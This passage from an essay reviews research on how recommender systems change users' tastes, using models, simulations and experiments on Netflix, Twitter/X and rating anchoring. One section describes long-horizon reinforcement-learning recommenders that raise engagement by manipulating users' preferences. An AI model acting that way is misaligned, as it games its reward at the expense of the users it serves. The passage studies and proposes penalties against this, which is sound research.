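Suppose a viewer is at (0.6, 0.8), where the first number is her taste for baking and the second her taste for crime. The service shows her a baking programme at (1, 0), which she likes by 0.6, and η is 0.5. The rule adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to her first number, giving (0.9, 0.8), or about (0.75, 0.66) after rescaling. Her liking for the programme has risen from 0.6 to 0.75. After five showings it is 0.98, while her liking for a pure crime drama has fallen from 0.8 to 0.17. (A viewer who started at (−0.6, 0.8) would have come to detest baking just as quickly.)

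The service never showed this viewer the crime drama she originally preferred, yet her engagement is now almost as high as it can be. Her liking for the item shown fell short of a perfect score by 0.4 at the first showing, 0.25 at the second and 0.14 at the third, and the total shortfall never exceeds about 0.92, however long she stays. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total is limited for any single item that the user likes even slightly at the start. The recommender only has to find out whether her initial preference for the item is positive or negative. In this model, therefore, high engagement is very weak evidence of whether the system found what she liked or she came to like what it showed.

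If every user repeatedly receives the nearest item, everyone around that item ends up with the same tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". Unlike polarisation, it can leave many separate groups in the audience, but the variety within each group disappears.

They suggest judging a recommender by how closely the user's current tastes match her original ones. Always showing her the closest item does badly. Suppose her tastes lie midway between two programmes, at an angle of 30° from each. If she sees only one, her tastes drift until they match it, and the match with her original tastes falls permanently to cos 30°, or about 0.87. If the recommender picks between the two at random, the pulls cancel out on average and her tastes stay close to where they began. This works only if she becomes less easily influenced over time (otherwise her tastes keep swinging back and forth), the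 catalogue has suitable items on all sides of her tastes, and her original tastes are known.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study a system that keeps updating its estimates of a user's preferences while those preferences change. They assume that her reactions are always somewhat more extreme than the system's estimate, except where she is neutral. For example, if the system estimates that a moderately impressionable user has a 62% chance of liking a video, her actual chance is 79%. When the system raises its estimate to match, her chance of liking the video rises further. They prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process has no stable resting point. It could stop only if she were completely indifferent, and even the slightest preference grows.

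In both models a mild preference can become a strong one, but the recommender's role differs. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the user's eventual preference depends on which item the system repeats. In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, the user exaggerates leanings that the system has already attributed to her, and in their simulations this happened faster when the system concentrated on its highest-scoring items. Lankireddy and colleagues also find that algorithms that explore less can polarise tastes.

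Neither rule is based on measurements of how people's tastes change. Both leave out boredom, which would push tastes away from whatever the service repeats, and the second practically assumes amplification, since the user's taste always moves further than the system's estimate of it. Kalimeris and colleagues, three of whom worked at Facebook, ran an experiment on the site. They took users for whom borderline nudity had made up, on average, more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week, and cut such videos' ranking scores to a tenth. Over three weeks, with 37,000 people in each group, the treated users saw fewer of these videos and interacted with content up to 2% more. This suggests that the previous mix hadn't suited them very well, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's taste had changed.

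### The incentive to make people easier to satisfy

In the models so far, any change in taste is a side effect of recommendations that the system chose for other reasons. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) considers a system that can increase engagement by changing users' tastes. Some companies train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out sequences of actions and learns which ones produce the most total reward. If the reward is engagement over several months, a recommendation can increase it by changing how the user responds to later ones.

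Suppose the programmes a viewer likes now produce 0.5 units of engagement a day. A service could instead show her talent contests, which produce only 0.3 a day for the first three days but 0.8 a day once she has acquired a taste for them. Over ten days, her present favourites yield 5 units and the contests yield (3 × 0.3) + (7 × 0.8) = 6.5. A system that maximises today's engagement will not show her the contests, but one that maximises the ten-day total will. The second system only has to detect that the contests produce more engagement over the ten days, which requires neither a concept of taste nor an instruction to manipulate anyone.

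Carroll and colleagues suggest that some tastes might be more profitable than others, either because the service has more content for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Ordinary measures of engagement don't account for changes in taste, so a system that completely replaced a user's tastes would score well as long as she kept watching. Carroll and colleagues also say that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

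A company could avoid the incentive to change people's tastes by training its recommender only for immediate engagement, but their tastes might still change, because the recommender could keep showing someone the same baking programme. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose predicting how a new recommender would change people's tastes before anyone uses it, and training it to avoid changes that look suspicious.

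### From a log of menus to a penalty

The method starts with a log of past menus and the choices people made from them. The operator trains a neural network to predict each choice from the user's earlier history. The network gives a probability for each taste the user might have at that moment, and a fixed formula combines those probabilities with the menu to predict the choice. If the formula predicts a baking programme and the user picks a crime programme, training adjusts the probabilities. The history includes the menus as well as the choices, so the network can learn that people who saw many baking programmes later choose as if they liked baking more.

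The formula is similar to the one used earlier for the heist film, but without the recommendation bonus. Carroll and colleagues need to assume a formula like this because tastes never appear in the log. They concede that different beliefs about someone's tastes can predict the same choices. If people also choose items because of their position on the page, as the Netflix research suggests, the network could attribute a series of choices of well-placed titles to a growing taste for them.

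The operator can then try out a recommender that nobody has used yet. The network estimates a real user's current tastes from her history, and the new recommender produces a menu for her. The computer samples a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds the menu and the choice to her history, and repeats the process for as many steps as the operator wants. Averaging over many runs gives a forecast of how her tastes would develop.

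To judge the forecast, Carroll and colleagues compare it with "safe shifts", which are ways of changing (or not changing) that the designer trusts not to be particularly harmful. They don't claim to know which changes are good. They use two baselines:

- Initial preferences are the tastes the user had at the start, so any departure from them counts as suspect.
- Natural preference shifts are the changes she would undergo if her menus were random.

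The second baseline allows for changes in taste that would happen anyway. It is based on an ideal user who could see and take in all the content there is and decide for herself how her tastes should develop, unhindered by a small and biased menu. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so Carroll and colleagues approximate her situation with random menus, which at least keep the recommender from determining what a user sees.

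They measure the distance between two sets of tastes using the items the user picks. At each step, they take the chosen item's value to the user under the new recommender and subtract the value it would have for her if she had the safe tastes. Suppose someone has come to love talent contests and values one at 0.9. If she would have valued it at 0.2 with her initial tastes and at 0.3 after random menus, the distances are 0.7 and 0.6.

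The penalised system maximises engagement minus a weighted sum of the distances. The simulations give equal weight to three values of each chosen item: its value to the user as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would have become with random menus. The contest scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4. A crime drama that she values at 0.6 in all three cases scores 1.8, so the penalised system ranks it higher even though she would enjoy the contest more tonight.

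### Simulated users on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could compare the estimated tastes with the true ones, which no real service can observe. In the simulation, tastes and items are points on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and her taste, so it ranges from 1 when the two match to −1 when they are on opposite sides. Users' tastes start at around 130°.

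How consistently the users choose depends on their tastes. Carroll and colleagues set the consistency to peak at 1 for tastes at 80° and at 4 for tastes at 270°. Under their choice formula, a user at 80° who picks from an even mix of everything gets an average value of about 0.45, while a user at 270° gets about 0.86. A recommender can therefore get much more engagement by shifting users' tastes to 270°.

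The simulated users' tastes are also easy to shift. Under a rule adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and co-authors, the users expect future menus to resemble the current one and tend to adopt tastes that those menus would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. No real users took part, so the results can't show how often real recommenders manipulate their users.

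The researchers trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each and tested it on another 2,500. Its estimates of users' tastes were nearly as good as those of an exact calculation that used the true rule of change. The estimates remained fairly accurate when the network was given a somewhat wrong choice formula, although larger errors in the formula made them worse.

In the first comparison, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers calculated the scores using the true rule. The table gives totals averaged over 1,000 runs. Small differences between the sums and their parts come from rounding.

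| Training | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-menu tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training produced the most engagement but the lowest sum. It moved users far from their original preferences and concentrated them in one region of the circle. Their eventual choices had about zero value overall when judged by their initial preferences, and negative value when judged by the preferences they would have developed with random menus. Short-horizon training pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

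The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is almost 30%, which few companies would accept willingly. The penalised long-horizon system compares better with the unpenalised short-horizon system, with only about 8% less engagement.

The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum, so its large gain in that sum shows that the training worked, but doesn't show that the sum measures what is good for people. The separate columns are more useful because they show that the system could satisfy people by two other standards without losing most of their engagement.

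A real operator wouldn't know the true rule by which users' preferences change, so the researchers also trained recommenders on users simulated by the network. When they tested the penalised long-horizon system on the true rule, it scored 15.52, almost as much as before. This is the most encouraging result in the paper because it means the penalty still worked despite the network's errors.

The network's estimates were much less reliable for recommenders that had no penalty. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised system trained on the imitation users, when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones, so an operator comparing them would have picked a better system. But an operator checking whether a single system was safe enough would have received a far too optimistic estimate.

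The training data also made the task easier than it would be on a real service. About 40% of the logged menus were the same even mix of everything that served as the random baseline, so the network had plenty of examples of how people respond to that mix. A streaming service might log a few random slots but hardly any random pages, so it would have to extrapolate to a situation its users had almost never been in.

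### Are the safe shifts safe?

A random feed also changes users' preferences. In the simulation, random menus moved users from 130° towards 80°, a drift that is "natural" only in the sense that no recommender chose the menus. Similarly, Dean and Morgenstern report that, under the rule they borrowed from Hązła and co-authors, the population almost certainly splits into two opposed camps if everyone sees the same randomly chosen items for long enough. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a theoretical study of how to limit shifts in opinion, cites evidence that real users tend to follow even random recommendations closely.

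Random menus also reflect the make-up of the catalogue. On Netflix, a random page of 25 titles would include about twelve from the least-played half of the catalogue and about one from the most popular 5%. Someone who spent a year with such pages might acquire tastes she would never have developed by browsing, talking to friends or reading reviews. Her menus would be as small as before and biased towards whatever the company had licensed in bulk. She would still be very unlike the ideal user, who sees everything and directs her own development.

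The initial preferences in the log may themselves come from a recommender, so a service that introduced the penalty today might protect whatever its previous algorithm had done to people. Carroll and colleagues suggest using the network to work backwards from later choices to the user's tastes when she joined, then forwards again under a different recommender. In their tests, the forward step was less accurate than ordinary forecasts. The log also doesn't cover the time before her first visit, and she may have arrived with tastes from another service. The experiment on X shows how hard it is to find a starting point unaffected by a recommender, because people who switched off its algorithm kept the accounts they followed.

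Both baselines also penalise learning that users would welcome. Suppose a viewer who has always watched police dramas would come to love Korean films if a recommender introduced her to them. She would value a Korean film at 0.9 after the change, at 0.1 by her initial tastes, and at 0.1 by the tastes she would develop under random menus, which would rarely include one. These values add up to 1.1, while a police drama that she values at 0.6 by all three standards scores 1.8. The penalised system will therefore keep recommending police dramas, however much she would have come to enjoy Korean films.

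Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They say no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They also say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed. A designer could add further baselines, such as changes the user has said she wants. How much weight her earlier tastes deserve is a moral question that the network can't settle.

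The penalty can also miss a change that a designer might want to prevent. Suppose the catalogue contains only baking programmes and crime dramas, and a viewer likes both equally, at (0.71, 0.71). If random menus leave her tastes unchanged, any programme scores 0.71 by each of the three standards, or 2.13 in total. If the service shows her only baking until her tastes reach (1, 0), a baking programme scores 1 + 0.71 + 0.71 = 2.42. At equal weights, the penalised system gains by narrowing her tastes, because she always liked baking programmes fairly well. It loses nothing for destroying her interest in crime dramas, since the measure covers only what she picks and she no longer picks them. Dean and Morgenstern compare her tastes directly, so their measure would fall from 1 to 0.71.

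### Penalising harm or requiring variety

A designer may care more about where a change in preference leads than about the change itself. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a service that never recommends harmful content. Users can still ignore the recommendations and look for something themselves, and what they find may be harmful. To get many clicks with little harm, the system maximises the chance of a click minus a penalty multiplied by the chance of harm.

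If tastes are fixed, the penalty, however large, does not change the menu that the system shows. Suppose that when a user doesn't click on a recommendation, she finds something for herself, and 20% of what she finds is harmful. If she clicks 70% of the time, the chance of harm is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. If the service raises her click rate to 80%, the chance of harm falls to 4%. The menu that attracts the most clicks therefore also minimises harm.

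That can change if consumption changes tastes. Suppose the menu with 80% clicks consists of violent but permitted videos, and watching them doubles the harmful share of what she finds for herself to 40%. The chance of harm is now 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, and the less popular menu is safer. Chee and colleagues prove that an obvious remedy can also fail badly. In this remedy, the system picks the best menu for the user's current tastes, works out how her tastes would settle, and repeats. It treats her tastes as fixed each time it picks a menu, so the penalty never affects which menu it picks. When choosing a menu, the system has to account for how that menu will change her tastes.

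They tested such a system using tastes estimated from MovieLens ratings, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's guide for parents rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. For science fiction, their system produced harmful choices 3.7% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a system that treated tastes as fixed, and clicks 81% of the time, compared with 75%. For fantasy, it did no better than the flawed remedy. The ratings were real, but the researchers simulated the changes in taste. Also, a film with severe violence isn't necessarily bad for an adult.

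Unlike the penalty on change, this approach has the advantage of not penalising the discovery of Korean films. But someone has to decide which content to list as harmful, and the approach does not penalise shifts towards anything left off the list.

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, consider a constraint on behaviour instead. In their model, a user's choices depend on her past choices, and the recommender has to keep her overall consumption varied. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how her preferences respond, a system can learn those preferences and still perform nearly as well as the best sufficiently varied pattern of consumption. Variety helps partly because it keeps her away from habits that would be hard to reverse. The operator can check variety in the log without estimating anyone's original tastes, but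 the requirement wouldn't suit a viewer who only ever wanted police dramas.

### What a test on real people would require

More recently, *SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate people browsing a film service. In one test, the recommender showed 50 of these agents only action and horror films, and the agents then rated a random selection of 500 films. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate action and horror higher, and very different genres lower. This resembles the psychological exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. But the language models may have learned the pattern from text about people, and validation on other datasets is still needed, according to the paper. An operator could use such agents to look for faults in a penalty before trying it on people, but the agents' behaviour is not evidence of how quickly people's tastes change.

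The forecasts are easier to test than the idea of safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues point out that an operator can check predicted behaviour, but not predicted tastes, against the truth. The operator could train the network on old logs, randomly assign some users to a new recommender for several months, and then show everyone identical pages. If the network had learned how tastes develop, it would predict how the groups' choices on those pages differ. If it had learned only how people respond to the items in front of them, it would predict well during those months but badly on the identical pages.

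The random-menu baseline needs its own group of users, who would have to use random pages for just as long. The Netflix estimates suggest that people would watch less with random recommendations, so some of the group would probably cancel their subscriptions before the test ended. Those who stayed might be the people whose tastes random pages had changed the most.

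## Asking users what they prefer

If a service's log may not reflect what users prefer, the service can ask them. Their answers are an independent check only if the recommender hasn't influenced those answers too. That depends on when the service asks and on whether users can judge items other than those the recommender has already picked for them.

### Tastes measured before the first recommendation

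In an online experiment reported in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) measured people's tastes before any algorithm had recommended anything to them. The items were lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10, and the taste measured was each person's attitude to risk.

Participants were first offered a coin toss for $10 or nothing and named a threshold, the sure amount above which they would rather take the money than the toss. Someone who names $5 is neutral about risk, someone who names less is averse to it, and someone who names more seeks it. The computer then drew a sure amount at random. If this task determined the participant's bonus, she received the sure amount if it exceeded her threshold and otherwise the result of the toss. Misstating her threshold could only leave her worse off, so her answer was closer to a real choice than to an ordinary survey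 response.

Schleef used the threshold in a standard formula for attitudes to risk to calculate the value of any lottery to that person. Suppose a participant's threshold is $4. On a scale where $0 is worth 0 to her and $10 is worth 1, the formula gives a guaranteed $5 a value of 0.59. A lottery that pays $10 half the time and $5 the other half is worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.59) = 0.80.

The participants then chose from lists of ten lotteries, which one of two algorithms had selected from twenty and put in order. The "expected utility" algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The "platform" algorithm stood in for a company that has to pay for whatever people choose, so it ranked them by:

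score = value to the participant − (average payout ÷ $10)

For the participant in the example, the certain $5 scores 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09 and the other lottery scores 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. The platform algorithm therefore ranks the certain $5 higher, even though the other lottery always pays at least $5 and pays $10 half the time.

The analysis covered 284 Americans, who each made ten choices with one algorithm and ten with the other, in random order. They knew which choices came from "Algorithm 1" and which from "Algorithm 2", but not what either was designed to do. With the platform algorithm, they chose lotteries that paid $0.70 less on average. For comparison, a risk-neutral person using the other algorithm would get about $6. The loss was $0.57 per round when measured by the sure amount that each person would have found as good as the lottery. This figure is smaller because the platform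 algorithm gave people roughly the kind of risk they liked. People close to risk-neutral lost the most.

The lottery at the top of the list was the most common choice under both algorithms. Participants chose it 44.6% of the time with the expected utility algorithm and 21.3% with the platform algorithm. Picking at random from the ten listed would give 10%. These figures don't isolate the effect of position, because both algorithms tended to put lotteries that the participant had some reason to like at the top. Participants adapted by going about two places further down the platform algorithm's lists, but they couldn't choose any of the ten lotteries it had left out.

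Schleef's advance measurement provides an estimate of taste that contains no recommendation bonus, which the analyst in the heist film example lacked. With the expected utility algorithm, the average payout of the lotteries participants chose was about $0.20 higher for each extra dollar in their threshold. With the platform algorithm, it was only about $0.02 higher. An analyst who looked only at payouts in the second set of choices would wrongly conclude that cautious people and risk-seekers wanted almost the same thing.

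The measurement is imperfect because it relies on one answer and a formula. Participants rejected the top lottery more than half the time even when the formula rated it best for them. Some of those choices were probably mistakes, but some may reflect tastes that the formula doesn't capture. The $0.57 loss depends on the formula, but the $0.70 loss doesn't, because it is calculated from the lotteries' average payouts.

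Lotteries are also much easier to value than films or news. The list gives every prize and its probability, and one number about the participant is enough to estimate how much she would value a lottery she has never seen. No single question could do this for 7,000 films. A new subscriber may not know whether she enjoys Korean films until she has watched a few, and the value of a news story depends on what has happened that day and what she has already read. Schleef argues that online shopping partly resembles the experiment, because similar products with different spreads of star ratings are like safer and riskier bets. But Schleef also says the set-up is deliberately easier than real shopping, where prices and features differ too.

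### What people paid for the better algorithm

Some proposals for regulating platforms would let users choose among several recommenders. If people chose well, their choices would show which system served them best. Schleef tested whether they do by giving participants a dollar before a final ten rounds, along with a slider that set their chance of getting each of two algorithms. The middle position gave equal chances, and each percentage point away from it cost two cents.

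On average, participants paid 14 cents towards the expected utility algorithm, which raised their chance of getting it by seven percentage points. Only one of the final rounds could count towards the bonus, so at a loss of $0.57 per round, those seven points were worth about 4 cents. Nobody's expected winnings justified paying anything. Spending the whole dollar would turn an even chance into a certainty, which is worth half the difference between the algorithms. That is less than $1, because the difference was less than $2 for every possible attitude to risk.

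People's payments had little to do with how much they stood to gain from the better algorithm. That gain, the time the algorithm saved them, their attitude to risk and the order of the algorithms together explained only about 3% of the variation in payments. Schleef concludes that offering people a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them. The experiment supports this only for small differences between algorithms, because paying nothing was the best decision for everyone. It can't show whether people would recognise an algorithm that cost them much more, or whether they would choose better if someone told them what each algorithm was designed to do.

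### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Researchers can't usually reach people before a recommender does. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues instead asked existing users to judge individual posts. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

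Participants then saw all these tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also said how left- or right-leaning it was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how they felt about each side after reading it.

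Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. If "no" is scored as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1, and answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, the overall gain would equal about one answer in twenty moving up a step. The loss for political tweets would equal about one in seven moving down a step.

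The algorithm looks much better when judged by engagement, since people in Twitter's own randomised tests had spent more time on the service with it than with a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues therefore argue that the algorithm satisfied users' revealed preferences but not their stated ones, particularly on politics. The tweets it selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other side (by 0.24) than those in the chronological feed. They also left participants feeling worse about that side (by 0.17).

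This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, because the same people judged both sets of tweets without knowing the source. It is weaker evidence about which is the better guide to what is good for them. Someone might reject an angry tweet because she regrets the time she spends on such tweets, or because she thinks a sensible person ought to reject it. In the survey, she also had to consider about twenty tweets one by one, while on Twitter she would have scrolled past many of them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a large national study.

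### Ranking tweets by the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed from the answers. They scored each participant's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1, as above, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's feed, these tweets contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile.

The reduction in hostility was one-sided, though. The new feed removed tweets by the participant's political opponents and attacks on her own side, but left about as many attacks on her opponents. Participants' feelings about either side didn't differ detectably between the new feed and Twitter's. Milli and colleagues warn that ranking by stated preference could expose people to more material that confirms what they already believe. They could avoid much of this by breaking ties in favour of tweets without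 hostility towards the other side. Such hostility then fell sharply, and participants didn't see more from their own side. But that rule reflects the researchers' judgement about what makes a good feed, and the participants hadn't asked for it.

The ranking is also coarse. If someone said "yes" to fourteen tweets, the simulation picked ten of them at random, so her answers only excluded the six she hadn't said "yes" to. A finer scale might have produced a different feed.

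More importantly, people could give an opinion only about tweets that had already reached them. The algorithm had picked about half of these for their expected engagement, and the rest came from accounts that participants followed. As Milli and colleagues point out, some participants might have welcomed polite tweets from political opponents, but the pool may have contained few of them. The available tweets therefore limit stated preferences as well as choices. Someone who rejects nineteen of her twenty tweets tells the service very little about what she would rather see. The seven-week experiment on X suggests that the followed accounts aren't a neutral sample either.

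### Values instead of posts

A question that doesn't refer to any particular post avoids some of this problem. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with what those people said mattered to them in general. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed an extension that collected posts from the accounts they followed and from the algorithmic feed. A language model then labelled the posts by which of 19 basic values they expressed, such as tradition, caring or the preservation of nature.

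The researchers compared how each person ranked the values by importance with how common each value was in posts from accounts she followed. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation between people's rankings and the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

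Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learns from people who argue with posts they dislike. The posts that participants liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlations were close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user replies angrily to a post and the system then shows her more posts of the same kind, she may reply angrily again.

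This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The extension recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people whose posts had value labels. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues also say that the mechanism still needs an experimental test. If it holds up, one remedy would be for a service to give less weight to replies and more to likes and reposts. It could do this without a survey, though it would have needed the survey to find out that replies were the problem.

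The values people reported depend less on which posts they were shown than their opinions of twenty tweets do, since someone can say they care about tradition without having seen a post about it. But these values are also less useful for building a feed, because someone who values caring may still find most posts about it dull. Since participants were already active on X when they reported their values, the survey also lacks the main advantage of Schleef's design.

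### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many services display a predicted rating next to an item and later ask the user for her own. Engineers usually treat her rating as ground truth, assuming it reflects only her experience of the item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested this assumption in three laboratory experiments. In the first, all participants watched the same television episode and rated it out of five stars. Before collecting the ratings, the researchers told some participants that a recommender had predicted 1.5 stars and others that it had predicted 4.5. Neither number was based on the participant's tastes.

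Psychologists call a number an anchor if it shifts a later judgement towards itself. The predicted ratings acted as anchors, even though people gave their own ratings just after watching. Those ratings shifted in proportion to the change in the prediction. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed, so people weren't simply reacting to any number on the screen.

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this and later work and puts the average effect on users' own ratings at about 0.35 stars for each star added to or taken from the predicted rating. Studies of films, television programmes, songs and jokes have all found an effect. In another experiment, people heard samples of songs and named the price they would pay for each. Raising a song's predicted rating by one star raised that price by almost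 20%, even though participants were spending real money.

*Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), by the same team, tested ways of displaying predictions that might remove the bias. A real recommender predicted how much each participant would like a series of jokes. The researchers raised some predictions by one star and lowered others by one star, then displayed them in one of seven ways. The table shows the difference between people's ratings after a raised prediction and after a lowered one, adjusted for the system's original prediction.

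| Display of the prediction | Difference in users' ratings, in stars |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars and a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary | 0.45 |

The predictions differed by two stars, and users' ratings shifted by 22% to 40% of that difference. None of the displays removed this bias, although graphics generally reduced it. In a second experiment, the bias was larger when people answered in the same format as the prediction. It was 0.79 stars when both were numbers, and 0.49 stars when people saw a graphic and answered with a number.

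Omitting the predicted rating works better. When people saw a list of recommended items without predicted ratings, Adomavicius and colleagues detected no bias in the ratings they later gave those items. So a service may be able to recommend a film without distorting the viewer's rating of it, as long as it doesn't tell her what rating to expect. But predictions may also help her decide what to watch, and the researchers leave open whether a service can keep that benefit without the bias.

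### How anchored ratings enter the feedback loop

Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, and the service predicts 4. If her rating moves 0.35 stars toward the prediction for each star of difference, she gives the film 3.35. The service then measures an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1. Anchoring therefore makes the recommender look more accurate than it is, and the next round of training uses the inflated rating.

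This error can shrink over time. If the service now predicts 3.35 for a second viewer with the same tastes, she will give the film about 3.12, and a third viewer will give it about 3.04. The ratings approach 3 because each viewer corrects about two thirds of the remaining error. Anchoring alone slows the correction but doesn't prevent it, as long as people keep watching and rating the film.

The result is different if the service adds a star to every prediction it displays, perhaps to promote films that are cheap to license. The ratings then settle at about 3.54. At that point the service displays 4.54, and viewers' ratings move 35% of the way from 3 to that number. More ratings won't reveal the problem, because the service adds the extra star every time. An engineer who used the ratings to check whether the service was promoting the wrong films would find that viewers seemed to like those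 films.

It isn't clear whether the predictions change how much people enjoy an item or only what they report. The higher prices for songs suggest that the effect isn't just careless use of a rating scale, but people might reasonably treat a prediction as evidence of quality, as they may with recommendations of films they haven't seen. Adomavicius and colleagues call the effect "preference pollution" because designers expect ratings to be free of it. They also note that little research has examined whether it lasts. A delayed survey would solve the problem if someone's opinion of a joke returned to normal the next day, but not if she had come to like the joke more.

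Even without anchoring, ratings have the same gaps as a log of plays, because people mostly rate what they have chosen to watch.

### How many people have to answer

A practical objection is that few people rate anything or adjust their settings. Milli and colleagues say that services receive far more clicks than survey answers or uses of controls such as "show less", which makes stated preferences harder to predict. Even quick reactions can be scarce. In the data from X, 1,023 people viewed 31,536 posts in a day, but only 149 of those people produced the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers could analyse. People who do use the controls often struggle to get the recommendations they say they want.

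How many answers a service needs depends on what they are for, and comparing two recommenders takes surprisingly few. At the usual significance threshold, a survey needs about 4,400 independent answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the overall gap in the Twitter audit. It needs about 500 per group to detect the larger gap in political tweets. A service with two million users could get enough answers for either comparison by asking one user in a hundred, even if only 45% of them replied. Non-response could still bias the result if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

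In a two-month experiment (Northwestern University, 2026), researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that reduced the influence of toxic posts and very frequent posters. They asked participants about their experience every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts while people continued to enjoy the platform. The weekly surveys could detect differences in how people felt about each feed that click counts might miss, but the experiment didn't test whether a service could use such answers to choose posts for each person.

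Personalising a feed takes many more answers than any service will collect, so the service has to predict most of them. It might show a question such as "How interested are you in this post?" after a small random share of views. A model then learns how the answers relate to the post and to what the user did with it, and predicts how everyone else would have answered. The service adds the predicted answer to its ranking score. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already do this and that it can make people more likely to keep using the service. That is encouraging, because companies that sell advertising have little reason to adopt a method that drives users away. But the evidence is a consensus among insiders rather than a published experiment, and engagement still has most of the influence on ranking.

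Predicting users' answers also brings back some of the original problem. Suppose 70% of people who spend a long time reading angry posts say they don't want more of them. A model that uses only reading time will predict that answer for the whole group and be wrong about the other 30%. The model is also trained on posts that the current recommender selects. After the recommender changes, people may spend a long time on different posts for different reasons, so the service has to keep surveying new samples of users, including about some posts it would not otherwise have shown them.

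## Whether choices can be the standard for alignment

Even a service that knew exactly what each user would choose from any menu would need a reason to believe that giving users what they would choose makes them better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that research on recommender systems offers no sound reason to believe this. They say the field justifies its systems by their benefit to users, and measures that benefit by how well the systems satisfy users' preferences. But in their view, the field has no coherent account of how preference and choice relate to welfare (how well a person's life goes for her), and it relies on economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have undermined.

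### From choosing to being better off

The usual justification rests on three premises:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. People are better off when they get what they prefer.
3. A recommender that predicts people's choices helps them get what they would choose.

If all three are true, a recommender that predicts choices well makes its users better off. The philosopher James Fanciullo describes the first two premises as the received view among economists who study welfare. In *On Sense and Preference*, he points out that these premises make welfare measurable, because choices are easy to record, and he suspects that this may be the only reason to accept them.

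People's choices do not reflect their preferences when they miscalculate, act on false beliefs or lack willpower. A viewer may start a fourth episode at one in the morning although she would rather be asleep. The recommendation bonus can have the same effect, as when a viewer watches the title at the top of the page instead of one she likes slightly more.

Even a perfectly rational person can end up worse off by getting what she prefers. Fanciullo's example is a person who prefers to suffer some harm so that somebody else doesn't have to.

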